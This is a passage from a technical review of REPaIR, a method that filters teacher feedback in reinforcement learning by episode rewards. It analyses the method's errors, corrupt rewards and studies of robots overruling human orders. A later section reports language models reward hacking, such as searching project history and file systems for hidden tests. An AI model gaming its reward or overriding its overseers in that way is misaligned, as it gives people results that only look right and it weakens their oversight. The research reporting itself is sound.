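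With perfect feedback, the learner earned 16% more than one without a teacher. It earned 4% more when 75% of the labels were correct and 2% less when 60% were correct, but neither of these differences was significant. Tuning mattered a lot, since the best of ten random combinations of settings gained 35% with perfect feedback.

Wei and colleagues did not test REPaIR, and their errors fell on individual labels at random instead of on whole states, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But their learner was given the true error rate and still gained nothing from a teacher who was right 60% of the time, so knowing the error rate is not enough if the learner can't tell which labels are wrong.

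### Choosing whether to use the filter

A designer who knows the teacher is right almost everywhere should fix trust at a high level and leave REPaIR out, especially with the TAMER methods. If the teacher is wrong almost everywhere, Policy Shaping with a low $C$ is the better choice. If the teacher is right in about 40% of states, REPaIR is much safer than any fixed level of trust, but the designer could instead ignore the teacher.

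REPaIR is most useful to a designer who doesn't know how good the teacher is. It slows learning somewhat with a good teacher but protects against a bad one. However, designers usually pick a teacher because they expect it to be right more often than wrong. For teachers like that, the unfiltered methods did as well as REPaIR or better in 64 of 90 comparisons, even though these include the Policy Shaping settings that reverse everything the teacher says.

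## When does the trust score misjudge correct feedback?

REPaIR often slowed learning when the teacher was always right. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues explain that learners with a high fixed level of trust can take full advantage of correct feedback. REPaIR can also turn correct criticism into praise. A high reward record shows only that an action can be part of a good episode, and the teacher may be criticising it because a better action was available. The experiments do not isolate these errors, but the published formula and task are enough to calculate them.

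### A pointless detour

Suppose the learner in the bin task has put three objects in bin one, which needs four. It takes one out, puts it back and then finishes correctly with no other wasted moves. A perfect teacher criticises the removal. The two extra moves cost two points, so the episode totals 92 instead of 94, and 92 becomes the record for the removal. If the records in the table run from −110 to 94, the trust score of the criticism is

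$$t = 1 - \frac{92 - (-110)}{94 - (-110)} = \frac{2}{204} \approx 0.01$$

The filters for Policy Shaping and TAMER-P invert feedback with a score of 0.05 or less, so both turn this correct criticism into praise. TAMER-W's filter inverts feedback only when the score is zero, and it discards the criticism instead. The record never falls, so later episodes can't repair the error by lowering it.

More generally, if an action's record is $c$ points below the best record in the table, criticism of that action has a trust score of $c$ divided by the range of the records. With a range of 204, the two filters invert criticism whenever $c$ is 10 or less, so even in an episode with five pointless detours, they would treat criticism of each detour as praise. A filter keeps the criticism only if $c$ is at least 71 points with Policy Shaping, 173 with TAMER-P and 194 with TAMER-W.

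More exploration would not solve the problem. If the learner explored the bin task so thoroughly that every record reached its highest possible value, the lowest record would be −26, for putting all 16 objects in the bins and ending the task. Adding or removing an object would always have a record of at least 65, because the learner can undo the mistake and still finish. Correct criticism of these moves would therefore never score above about 0.24, and all three filters would discard or invert it. The filters could accept only criticism of ending the task at the wrong time.

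The harm depends on the learning algorithm. TAMER-P initially chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback 80% of the time. After the inversion, it predicts praise both for removing a needed object and for putting one in. With Policy Shaping, accurate Q-values can eventually outweigh the false praise.

Inverted criticism therefore plausibly explains some of REPaIR's losses with perfect feedback, in addition to the researchers' explanation. It is unlikely to be the only cause, because TAMER-W's filter rarely inverts feedback and still lost to six of the ten fixed settings. That filter also discards praise for any action with a record below 84, so the learner loses a lot of correct feedback.

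The record doesn't show whether a detour was necessary. In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) used a simulated teacher that objected whenever a robot arm moved away from its target. They point out that this teacher can be wrong when there is an obstacle, because the arm may have to move away first. REPaIR would rightly invert the objection in that case, since the best episodes include the move. With no obstacle, the objection is correct, but REPaIR would probably still invert it, because the arm can move away, come back and finish with a high total reward.

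This is a form of the credit assignment problem. In a simple example from *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the learner's first action alone determines whether it gets the reward. REPaIR would still give every later action in a successful episode the same record as the first.

### A scale that depends on other episodes

An action's trust score can change even when the learner has found out nothing new about that action, because the highest and lowest records in the table set the scale.

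Praise for ending the bin task immediately, with both bins empty, is wrong, but it had a trust score of 0.49 when the records ranged from −110 to 94. If the lowest record is instead this action's own −10, the praise has a score of 0 and all three filters invert it. A single episode that runs to the 100-action limit can produce the higher score by leaving another action with a record of −110.

The scale is even less reliable before the learner first solves the task. No failed episode can total more than −10, which is what the learner gets for ending immediately. If the learner has tried this and some other action has a lower record, ending immediately has the highest record in the table. Correct criticism of that action then gets a trust score of 0, and all three filters turn it into praise. Until the learner finds a solution, the filters keep encouraging it to end episodes immediately, even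 though it can only find a solution by continuing.

Extreme scores are also unavoidable at the start. After two episodes with different totals, the table contains only two values, so every action has either the highest or the lowest. The filter then gives full trust to praise for any action in the better episode and none to criticism of it, even if both episodes failed.

### Too few episodes when feedback matters most

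The bin task has 153 states and five actions, so it has up to 765 state-action pairs. A perfect episode covers seven of them, so most records are based on very few attempts for much of a 100-episode run.

In larger tasks, the learner may never return to the same state. Blundell and colleagues found that between about 10% and 60% of state-action pairs in the five Atari games exactly matched an earlier entry in their table of best returns, but fewer than 0.1% did in a set of three-dimensional mazes. Without a repeat visit, a record is the total from one episode, so a good move in a failed attempt keeps that attempt's total. Blundell and colleagues handled new states by averaging the values of similar ones. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues suggest learning similarities between states as future work, but REPaIR as published has no such step.

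Cumulative reward can't support some correct praise until the learner succeeds at a later step. The credit assignment survey describes a task in which the learner must pick up a key and later use it to open a door. Picking up the key is worthless if the learner never opens the door. Until an episode includes both steps, cumulative reward gives no reason to trust a teacher who praises picking up the key.

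Yet a teacher is often most useful in the early episodes. Harnack and colleagues trained simulated arms of two robots, with two to seven joints, to reach targets, and varied how often the teacher stepped in. Early feedback helped in four of the five tasks. In one of those four, early in training, a four-joint arm with feedback on 99% of its actions failed about 50 percentage points less often than an arm without feedback. But at their best, the arms with this much feedback failed about 3 points more often than those without it.

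The researchers also found that too much early feedback delayed learning in all three tasks with the other robot, and that the best feedback frequency changed during training. Their results do not support a general rule that more early feedback is better. But where early feedback helps, a filter that needs many episodes will miss much of the benefit.

### Lucky episodes

The bin task is deterministic, so an action sequence that succeeds once will succeed again. In a random environment, a bad action can have a high record because the learner got lucky once.

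*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with one safe action and two gambles. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. After a single win, this gamble has the same record as the safe action, so a teacher who correctly criticises the gamble gets the same trust score as one who wrongly criticises the safe action.

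Paster and colleagues studied a different kind of program, which learns to imitate actions from past episodes that reached a chosen total. It makes a similar mistake, because the successful episodes include the wins from gambling but not the losses. In their experiment, it averaged −0.02, although always choosing the safe action would have earned 1. More data could not have corrected this. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the goal. REPaIR has this mismatch in a random environment, because it records the highest total while the learner's goal is a high average.

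Tests of Blundell and colleagues' method show how much noise can hurt a program that relies on its best results. *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) added noise to standard control problems, for example by reversing the sign of the reward 20% of the time or making half of all actions have no effect. On the easiest problem, balancing a pole on a cart, the method learned quickly but was too optimistic to solve the task. On harder problems, it failed to learn, while a standard deep Q-learning program learned slowly.

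These programs used the table to choose their actions, whereas REPaIR uses it only to judge a teacher. A learner with REPaIR can therefore recover through its Q-values, but the filter will keep giving it bad feedback. Storing the latest return instead of the highest may not fix this, since it did worse when Blundell and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments.

### Feedback attached to the wrong action

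REPaIR assumes that each piece of feedback belongs to the action the learner has just taken. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues chose tasks that allow feedback after every action, but people respond late when the learner acts quickly. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) therefore applied each signal to everything the learner had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. At 15 actions per second, the rate in Blundell and colleagues' Atari experiments, that window contains 57 actions. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) instead assumed one constant delay for everyone, and notes that earlier studies used inconsistent time windows.

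Even a short delay can cancel the benefit of feedback. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) simulated a teacher whose feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. A learner that ignored the delay would attach 70% of this feedback to the wrong action. In their maze task, adding the feedback directly to the reward helped when there was no delay, but with the delay it worked about as well as having no teacher. Their own method, which spread each signal over the last few steps, still learned faster, even though it assumed the wrong delays.

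Every action in an episode gets the same total, so episode totals can't reveal feedback that is applied to the wrong action. Suppose a teacher in the bin task correctly praises the learner for adding a needed object, but the praise arrives after the learner has mistakenly taken the object out again, so it is applied to the removal. If the removal has a record of 92, the misplaced praise has a trust score of 0.99 and all three filters keep it.

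A teacher's standards can also change. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined feedback from 50 people who trained programs to play three games. They found that similar behaviour often got very different ratings, and argue that people reward exploration at first but later expect progress towards the goal. In REPaIR, the trust scores for praise and criticism of the same action add up to 1 when both use the same record. So they can't both receive full trust, even if each was reasonable when the teacher gave it. Ji and Chen avoid comparing feedback from different stages of training by converting ratings into preferences only within five-second windows.

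### Feedback that shapes its own evidence

REPaIR judges the teacher by the cumulative rewards from the learner's attempts, but the teacher influences which actions the learner tries. If the teacher wrongly criticizes a good action, the learner may not try it often enough to reveal the mistake.

Suppose a good action has appeared only in one of the worst episodes, and the teacher wrongly criticises it. The criticism gets a high trust score, so the filter keeps it and the learner takes the action less often. With Policy Shaping at $C = 0.8$ and five actions that otherwise look equally good, one criticism reduces the chance of choosing the action from 20% to about 9%. Three reduce it to less than 1%, and five to about 0.05%. The action's record can improve only if the learner tries it again in a better episode, and the criticism has made that unlikely.

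Praise has the opposite effect, because the learner tries a praised action more often, and the best of many attempts tends to be higher than the best of a few. Suppose two actions are equally good and the episode totals for each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. An action's record will be about 31 points above its average total after 10 episodes and about 50 points above it after 100. The action tried more often therefore looks better, and praise for it looks more credible, even though the praise itself caused the extra attempts.

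Totals can vary this way even in a deterministic task, because the learner explores and makes different choices later in the episode. Exploration also limits the damage, since a learner that sometimes ignores the teacher can discover that a criticised action works. But the learner has to explore often enough to discover this while the feedback is still useful.

### Would averages work better?

One alternative is to store each action's average total instead of its highest. A lucky win would then be averaged with the losses, and an action would not look better just because the learner had tried it more often. *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?* (2017) argues that a random environment requires averaging somewhere, since methods without it may do well at first but soon settle on worse behaviour.

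However, averages need much more data. Suppose the learner wants to detect the two-point cost of a detour by comparing episodes with and without it. If totals have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 20$ and the true difference is $\delta = 2$, the standard formula for the number of episodes in each group is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 400}{4} \approx 1{,}570$$

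The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level (the risk of finding a difference that isn't there) and 80% power (the chance of finding one that is). The learner would need about 3,140 episodes to judge one action in one state, but the bin simulations lasted 100 episodes and the robot runs lasted 40. A standard deviation of 20 is modest for a task in which totals range from −110 to 94. If it were 40, the learner would need four times as many episodes.

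Detecting a serious mistake from averages takes far fewer episodes than confirming that a detour wastes two moves. A difference of 20 points requires 16 episodes per group. Ending the bin task immediately earns 104 points less than a perfect solution, so once the learner can solve the task, one or two episodes of each kind are usually enough to reveal the mistake.

The calculation treats the learner's behaviour as fixed, but the learner improves during training. A good action that the learner tried mostly in early episodes will have a low average cumulative reward because the learner chose poor actions afterwards. Using only recent episodes would reduce this problem but leave even less data.

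Averages are also biased downward when earlier results determine what the learner tries next. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that the learner keeps choosing an option that does unusually well at first, so its average returns to normal, but avoids one that does unusually badly, so its average stays low. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) analyses the size of this bias for widely used algorithms and finds that earning as much as possible during learning can conflict with keeping the bias small.

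*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can also be positive if someone picks the best-looking option or stops collecting data at a favourable moment. All three papers study simple repeated choices instead of long tasks, but a feedback filter has the same problem, and the teacher also influences which actions the learner repeats.

More complex methods try to remove luck from the totals before using them. ESPER, a method from Paster and colleagues, groups episodes so that an episode's group depends on the learner's behaviour and not on chance, then uses each group's average return. It earned the maximum of 1 in the gambling task. In the number puzzle 2048, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 for the program that used individual totals. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) divides an episode's return into a part caused by the learner's actions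 and a part caused by the environment. Either approach could make a trust score fairer in a random task, but the learner would first have to estimate how the environment behaves. Neither paper tests its method on feedback from a teacher.

### Comparing actions in the same state

Accurate Q-values give a more direct check on a teacher who criticises an action, because they show whether another action in the same state would have been better. When bin one has three objects and bin two is full, the correct next move is to add an object to bin one. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used, the Q-value of this move is −1 + 0.8 × 100 = 79. The Q-value of taking an object out instead is about 49, because the reward for finishing is then two steps further away. The two Q-values differ by 30 points, whereas the detour barely changed the episode totals.

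The same comparison can be wrong early in learning. Suppose all Q-values start at zero and the learner correctly adds an object before it has ever solved the task. With the learning rate of 0.8 from the bin simulations, the Q-value of adding the object falls to −0.8, while the Q-value of removing one, which the learner hasn't tried, is still zero. A filter based on the comparison would therefore reject correct praise for adding the object.

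Researchers have tested this kind of check on demonstrations, where a teacher shows the learner what to do. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) uses a rule called the Q-filter. The learner imitates a demonstrated action only if that action has a higher Q-value than the one the learner would have chosen. The rule sped up learning and stopped the imitation once the learner had found better actions, but results were mixed on longer tasks.

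Later studies found problems with the Q-filter. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), the filter did worse in every result than gradually reducing the teacher's influence. The paper suggests this may be because the filter switches abruptly between imitating and not imitating, and because the Q-values are wrong in the early steps. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance* (2019) points out that a difference between two controllers' Q-values reflects everything each would do afterwards, so the first action may not be responsible for it. Comparing actions within a state therefore reduces the credit assignment problem but doesn't always remove it.

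Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, address the early errors by training several estimators of the Q-values and measuring how much they disagree. One version of their method calculates the probability that the demonstrated action is better:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat Q_{\text{teacher}} - \hat Q_{\text{learner}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{teacher}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{learner}}^2}}\right)$$

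Here $\hat Q$ is the average estimate for an action, $\sigma$ is the spread of the estimates, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. If the teacher's action appears 30 points better, $p$ is 0.58 when each spread is 100 and 0.98 when each spread is 10. The learner imitates the action more strongly as $p$ rises.

In a simulated block-stacking task, Zhu and colleagues report a success rate of 92.0%, compared with 6.4% for an existing method. Their experiments used demonstrations, so a feedback filter might not benefit as much. But the formula avoids the extreme scores that REPaIR assigns after two episodes, because it gives a learner with little experience a probability near 0.5.

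A score near 0.5 reflects the uncertainty but gives the learner little help in deciding whether to believe the teacher. More decisive scores require more accurate Q-values, and by the time the learner has those, it needs the teacher less. Checking feedback against episode totals can produce a decisive score sooner, but this check also becomes more accurate as the learner improves and needs less feedback.

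The dilemma is less severe for mistakes that lose a lot of reward. Soon after the first success, the totals can show that praise for ending the bin task immediately is mistaken, while most of the Q-values are still wrong and the learner still needs a teacher. For reversible mistakes that lose little reward, such as the detour, it would be safer to leave the teacher's criticism alone than to invert it because of a two-point difference.

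## What if the reward is wrong and the teacher is right?

All the checks in the previous section compare feedback with the reward, using highest totals, average totals or Q-values. If the reward function leaves out something that people care about, every check shares that error. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues define correct feedback by the given reward, so under their definition a teacher who objects to something the reward favours is always wrong.

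Sridharan's method stores several policies to avoid assuming that the reward is correct. The bin simulations could not test this assumption because the reward and the simulated teacher's standard for good behaviour came from the same goal.

### A robot that grasps the wrong object

The cup robot earns +100 if something stops its fingers from closing. This reward works while the cup is the only object on the table. Suppose someone leaves a stapler on it one move from the gripper's starting position, and the cup is four moves away. Grasping the stapler gives an episode total of −1 + 100 = 99, and grasping the cup gives −4 + 100 = 96. The teacher, now a person, criticises the robot for picking up the stapler.

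If the worst episode so far had 15 moves and a failed grasp, the lowest record is −25. The trust score of the criticism is

$$t = 1 - \frac{99 - (-25)}{99 - (-25)} = 0$$

The filter on the physical robot inverts feedback with a score of zero, so criticism of grasping the stapler reaches the learner as praise. The move towards the stapler also has a record of 99, so the filter inverts criticism of that too. Praise for grasping the cup has a score of 121/124, or about 0.98, and the filter keeps it. The learner therefore gets positive feedback for both objects, and the person cannot tell it that one of them is wrong. By REPaIR's definition the filter is correct, because the best policy for this reward is to pick up the stapler.

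Removing REPaIR would help only for a while, because Policy Shaping still learns its Q-values from the reward. On the robot, the Q-values made each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q/0.1}$. Above the stapler, the Q-value is 100 for grasping and 79.1 for moving away and coming back. Once the robot has learned these values, they make grasping more than $10^{90}$ times as likely as moving away, before feedback is counted. The program counted at most 50 net criticisms of an action, which at $C = 0.8$ reduce its odds by a factor of about $10^{30}$. The person can therefore steer the robot away from the stapler early in learning but not later, and REPaIR removes that early influence too.

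A similar failure happened in a boat racing game that Everitt and colleagues describe. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored only about 20% more than winning, and it lost every race. Suppose winning earns 100, circling earns 120 and the lowest record is 0. REPaIR would invert criticism of circling. Praise for the moves in a winning race would get a trust score of 0.83. Policy Shaping would keep that praise, but TAMER-P and TAMER-W, whose filters require higher scores, would discard it.

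### Why the reward cannot reveal its own errors

Everitt and colleagues proved that a learner cannot detect such errors from rewards alone. In their model, the corrupt reward MDP, every state has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which expresses what the designers want, and an observed reward $\hat R(s)$, which the learner receives. A corruption function $C_s$ connects them:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

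They measure a policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy would. Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof uses pairs of mirror-image worlds. With rewards between 0 and 1, each true reward $r$ in one world becomes $1 - r$ in the other, and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The learner cannot tell the worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If $G$ and $G^-$ are its total true rewards in the two worlds over $t$ steps, then

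$$G + G^- = t$$

A learner that earns 90% of the possible true reward in one world earns 10% in the other. The house robot whose reward sensor is faulty in the shower has this problem. It might avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but its observations alone don't rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues cite this work as the reason they need a correct reward. The theorem shows that a designer must assume something about where the errors are, but it gives no reason to trust a reward over a teacher. Kessler Faulkner's team chose to assume that the reward has no errors.

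A learner that treats the reward only as evidence about the goal can still fail. Everitt and colleagues constructed tasks in which it does, even though at most two states have corrupt rewards, high rewards are common and the learner can go to any state and stay there. With 100 states whose rewards might be corrupt, the learner's average regret per step approaches 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What extra information helps

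In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the robot in the shower never receives anything that contradicts its broken sensor. If it could ask a person in the kitchen how good showering is, it would have a second source of information about that state's reward.

Everitt and colleagues worked out how many states a learner must observe from to find another state's true reward. Suppose at most $q$ states distort what the learner observes from them. The learner can find the true reward of any state that it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, the correct observations always outnumber the wrong ones. For example, if $q = 1$ and no state is known to be safe, the learner needs observations from three states.

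The theorem is about the number of places, but the same arithmetic applies to sources of information. When a reward and a single teacher disagree and either may be wrong, there is no majority. A third source, such as a camera that recognises staplers, could break the tie if its errors are independent of theirs. REPaIR instead treats the reward as correct.

A learner with no other view of the reward can still pursue it less aggressively. A quantilising learner picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. If most of these states are good, it will probably avoid the corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid with four tiles truly worth 0.9 and a corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. After a million steps, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.924 but a true reward of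 only 0.009. One quantilising learner averaged 0.915 observed and 0.765 true, though its results varied widely between runs. With only one good tile, the best quantilising learner reached a true reward of 0.378.

REPaIR works in the opposite direction, because a corrupt total that is only slightly higher than the honest ones sets the scale for every trust score.

### The case for overruling people

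People also make mistakes, and a machine that always obeys them will repeat those mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. The car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

In their model, a person knows what they want and the robot does not. The person orders an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow the order. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights represent the person's preferences. The person is more likely to order better actions but sometimes gets it wrong:

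$$P(\text{order } a) \propto e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

The person makes more errors when $\beta$ is higher. With $\beta = 2$ and two actions whose values differ by 2 points, the person orders the worse one about 27% of the time. An obedient robot therefore loses an average of 0.54 points per order. A robot that has inferred the person's preferences from many earlier orders can choose the better action every time.

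Milli and colleagues call the expected gain over obedience the autonomy advantage. They proved that this advantage is never negative for a robot that acts on its average estimate of the person's preferences, if its model of the person is right. Such a robot always obeys only if the person never errs. As it learns, its advantage approaches the maximum, and it eventually follows an order only if the order is the best one. It can gain more over obedience when the person makes more mistakes, but it also learns that person's preferences more slowly.

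This supports overruling a fallible teacher, but the robot in this model learns its goal from the person. When it disobeys an order, it relies on evidence from that person's other orders. REPaIR's goal is a fixed reward that feedback cannot change.

The advantage can also turn negative if the robot's model leaves out a feature the person cares about. In simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some would have done better by obeying every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still gained from their independence. In the stapler example, the feature missing from the reward is which object the robot holds.

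Milli and colleagues propose a test for this. If a robot picks the preferences that best explain its orders so far, it should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. The test robot obeys ten orders, then checks how often an estimate based on a single order would have led it to take the ordered action. If agreement is too low, its model probably lacks a feature, so it continues to obey. This robot did better than one without the test when its model lacked features, and just as well when the model was complete.

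REPaIR has no such test. A designer could check whether the filter inverts much of the feedback from a usually reliable teacher, although an unusually bad day for the teacher would produce the same pattern. The evidence from Milli and colleagues also comes only from simulated people who make random errors, in a game where each choice has no effect on the next. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience for now.

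### Letting corrections compete with the reward

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, assume that both the reward and the teacher may be wrong. Their algorithm, ICoPro, repeats three steps. The learner first acts in its environment, and a person reviews short segments of its behaviour. In each segment, the person can choose one state and name a better action for it.

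The learner then trains on these corrections alone until its preferred action matches them in 98% of cases. For a state $s$ in which the person named action $a^L$, it minimises

$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a^L,a)\big] - Q(s,a^L)$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for the person's action and 0.05 for every other action. This quantity reaches zero only when the person's action has a Q-value at least 0.05 above all the others. If a person told the cup robot to move away from the stapler, the value would be 100.05 − 79.1 = 20.95, and training would push the two Q-values together and then past each other.

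In the third step, the learner trains on the reward but keeps applying the same formula to the corrections, so that training on the reward does not erase them. It also applies the formula to states without corrections, using the choices of a recent copy of itself as labels. Unlike Policy Shaping, ICoPro therefore lets a teacher change what the learner finally learns.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on Atari games with simulated teachers that corrected at most 1% of the learner's actions. The table gives average scores for the larger of two correction budgets. For learning from corrections alone, the table lists the better of two methods.

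| Game | Reward only | Corrections only | ICoPro | Simulated teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
| Battlezone | 17,058 | 16,573 | 20,030 | 24,485 |
| Frostbite | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 | 5,648 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 | 3,540 |

Using both signals was at least as good as using either alone in every game. But these results are weak evidence about what happens when a reward and a teacher conflict, because each simulated teacher was a program that had trained for longer on the same simplified reward. They mainly show that corrections speed up learning.

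The driving experiments are a better test. The simulated teacher had learned from a reward that covered speed, lane changes and crashes, while the learners received various rewards, some penalising only crashes. ICoPro came close to the teacher's driving with every reward, whereas learning from the reward alone gave unstable results.

Jiang and colleagues also ran tests with real people, who gave fewer than 500 corrections per task. In the driving task, the reward penalised only crashes, and the instructions were to drive as fast as possible without crashing. ICoPro reached an average speed of 29.0, close to the maximum of 30, and crashed in 22% of episodes. A learner that used only the corrections averaged 27.9 and crashed in 41%.

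In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and should rescue divers, but the reward never properly credited this. With human corrections, ICoPro rescued an average of 3.2 divers per episode. The simulated teacher, which had trained on the reward for 46 times as many steps, rescued 1.9, and a learner that used only the human corrections rescued 2.1. So people can supply a goal missing from the reward, but this is easier than opposing the reward, since Seaquest didn't reward the learner for leaving divers behind.

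ICoPro relies on the reward and the person being wrong in different situations, so that each can make up for the other's errors. It performed well when fewer than 25% of the simulated corrections were random, but random errors are easier to average out than a shared misunderstanding. Jiang and colleagues leave for future work the question of which assumptions would guarantee that combining the two helps.

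### Using feedback to repair the reward

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) introduces ITERS, a method that treats human feedback as more reliable than the reward. It is for people who cannot write down the right reward but can recognise bad behaviour. The learner trains for a while, then shows the user its ten highest-scoring episodes. The user marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour and can explain what is wrong with it, for example by pointing to the actions or to a feature such as speed.

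ITERS creates thousands of variations on each marked stretch by keeping the parts the explanation identifies as important and randomising the rest. A neural network learns to predict how often the user has marked behaviour of that kind. In the next round of training, the learner's reward includes a penalty equal to this prediction times a weight, $\lambda$, so behaviour the user has marked more often receives a larger penalty.

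One of the three test tasks shows how ITERS differs from REPaIR. A learner on a 5-by-5 grid gets +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning on the spot. Reaching a goal four steps away earns −3 in total, while turning until time runs out earns 0, so the learner keeps turning. REPaIR would invert criticism of the turning, as in the stapler example. ITERS needed an average of only three marked stretches to match a learner trained on the correct reward.

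ITERS needed about four marked stretches in a stock management task where the reward left out delivery costs. It needed 123 in a driving task where the reward did not penalise lane changes, because unwanted lane changes can happen in many more ways.

All the users were simulated and never marked anything by mistake, so the experiments do not show how an unreliable user would affect the reward. Gajcin and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ by hand for each task, and the best value ranged from 0.1 to 2. On the grid, 0.2 worked worse than 0.1, perhaps because heavy penalties also discouraged good actions.

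### How often do trained models exploit their rewards?

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models that use tools or write code, where the reward often depends on passing automatic tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

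The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares that 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that such training can encourage exploits, but it comes from one family of models on one test. The survey also warns against pooling rates from different tests, since models can exploit only the flaws each test contains.

Closing known loopholes does not always remove the behaviour. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), nearly every model tested tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Even though the researchers had secured the environment, the models searched the project's history for the published fix and the file system for hidden tests. The researchers interpret this as a habit acquired in training environments where answers were available. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes such training, in which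 models copied existing solutions to earn the reward.

Teaching a model good values beforehand may not be enough either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models to follow written principles, then rewarded them on coding tasks with loopholes. The earlier training did not prevent reward hacking.

Some reward flaws involve no cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model (a program that scores other models' answers) that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures.

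Even a low rate of exploitation matters to a filter like REPaIR, because a single exploit can permanently set an action's record. If a learner exploited its reward in 0.6% of episodes, the chance of at least one exploit in 100 episodes would be 45%. At a rate of 13.9%, at least one exploit would be almost certain. These rates come from language models and may not apply to a small robot learner.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) treats unusually high scores as a reason for suspicion. METR inspected such runs by hand and found reward hacking in three groups of tasks. When it read every run in those groups, it found many more attempts, because inspecting high-scoring runs usually misses exploits that fail. ITERS similarly shows a person the learner's highest-scoring episodes, whereas REPaIR treats high scores as grounds for overruling the person.

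### When the reward may overrule a person

Overruling a teacher is safest when the teacher measures the same goal as the reward, but less reliably. The cup camera is such a teacher, because it reports only whether the gripper is approaching the cup. A person, however, may object because the reward is incomplete, so a designer needs stronger grounds for overruling them.

The designer should have tried to earn the reward without doing the task. During the development of the language model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an agent attacked the coding environments until it could no longer find an exploit in any of them. It found many that the developers had not noticed during training. For the cup robot, a designer could put other objects on the table and see which ones earn +100. Such a search can miss flaws, so people should also keep inspecting the highest-scoring episodes during training.

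Whether the reward can be used to check a person's feedback also depends on what they are objecting to. An episode's total reward can test the complaint that a route is too slow, but not the complaint that the robot is holding a stapler. A button for "good" and "bad" doesn't distinguish between these complaints, so the learner needs a way to collect explanations, as ITERS does, or the designer needs to ask the person.

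If these conditions do not hold, the designer should at least turn off inversion for criticism of high-scoring actions and have someone review the conflict. Wrongly inverting an objection encourages the behaviour the person was trying to stop, which is worse than losing one piece of information by wrongly discarding the objection.

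## Can feedback be judged by whether learning improves?

REPaIR's table of best totals is of little use when states are continuous, such as the exact angles and speeds of a robot arm's joints, because the learner may never visit the same state twice. Some methods therefore test whether the learner improves faster with the teacher's feedback than without it. This test uses the learner's overall performance, so it doesn't require the learner to revisit any state.

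The learner can't both follow and ignore the teacher in the same run. If its average episode total rises from 20 to 60 with feedback, the total might have stayed at 20 without it, or reached 70. A designer can try to predict the learning curve without feedback, train a second learner without the teacher, or calculate how a small change in the teacher's influence would affect the result. All three methods measure improvement by the environment reward, so, like REPaIR, they can label a valid objection as bad feedback when the reward is wrong.

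### Classifying feedback from the learning curve

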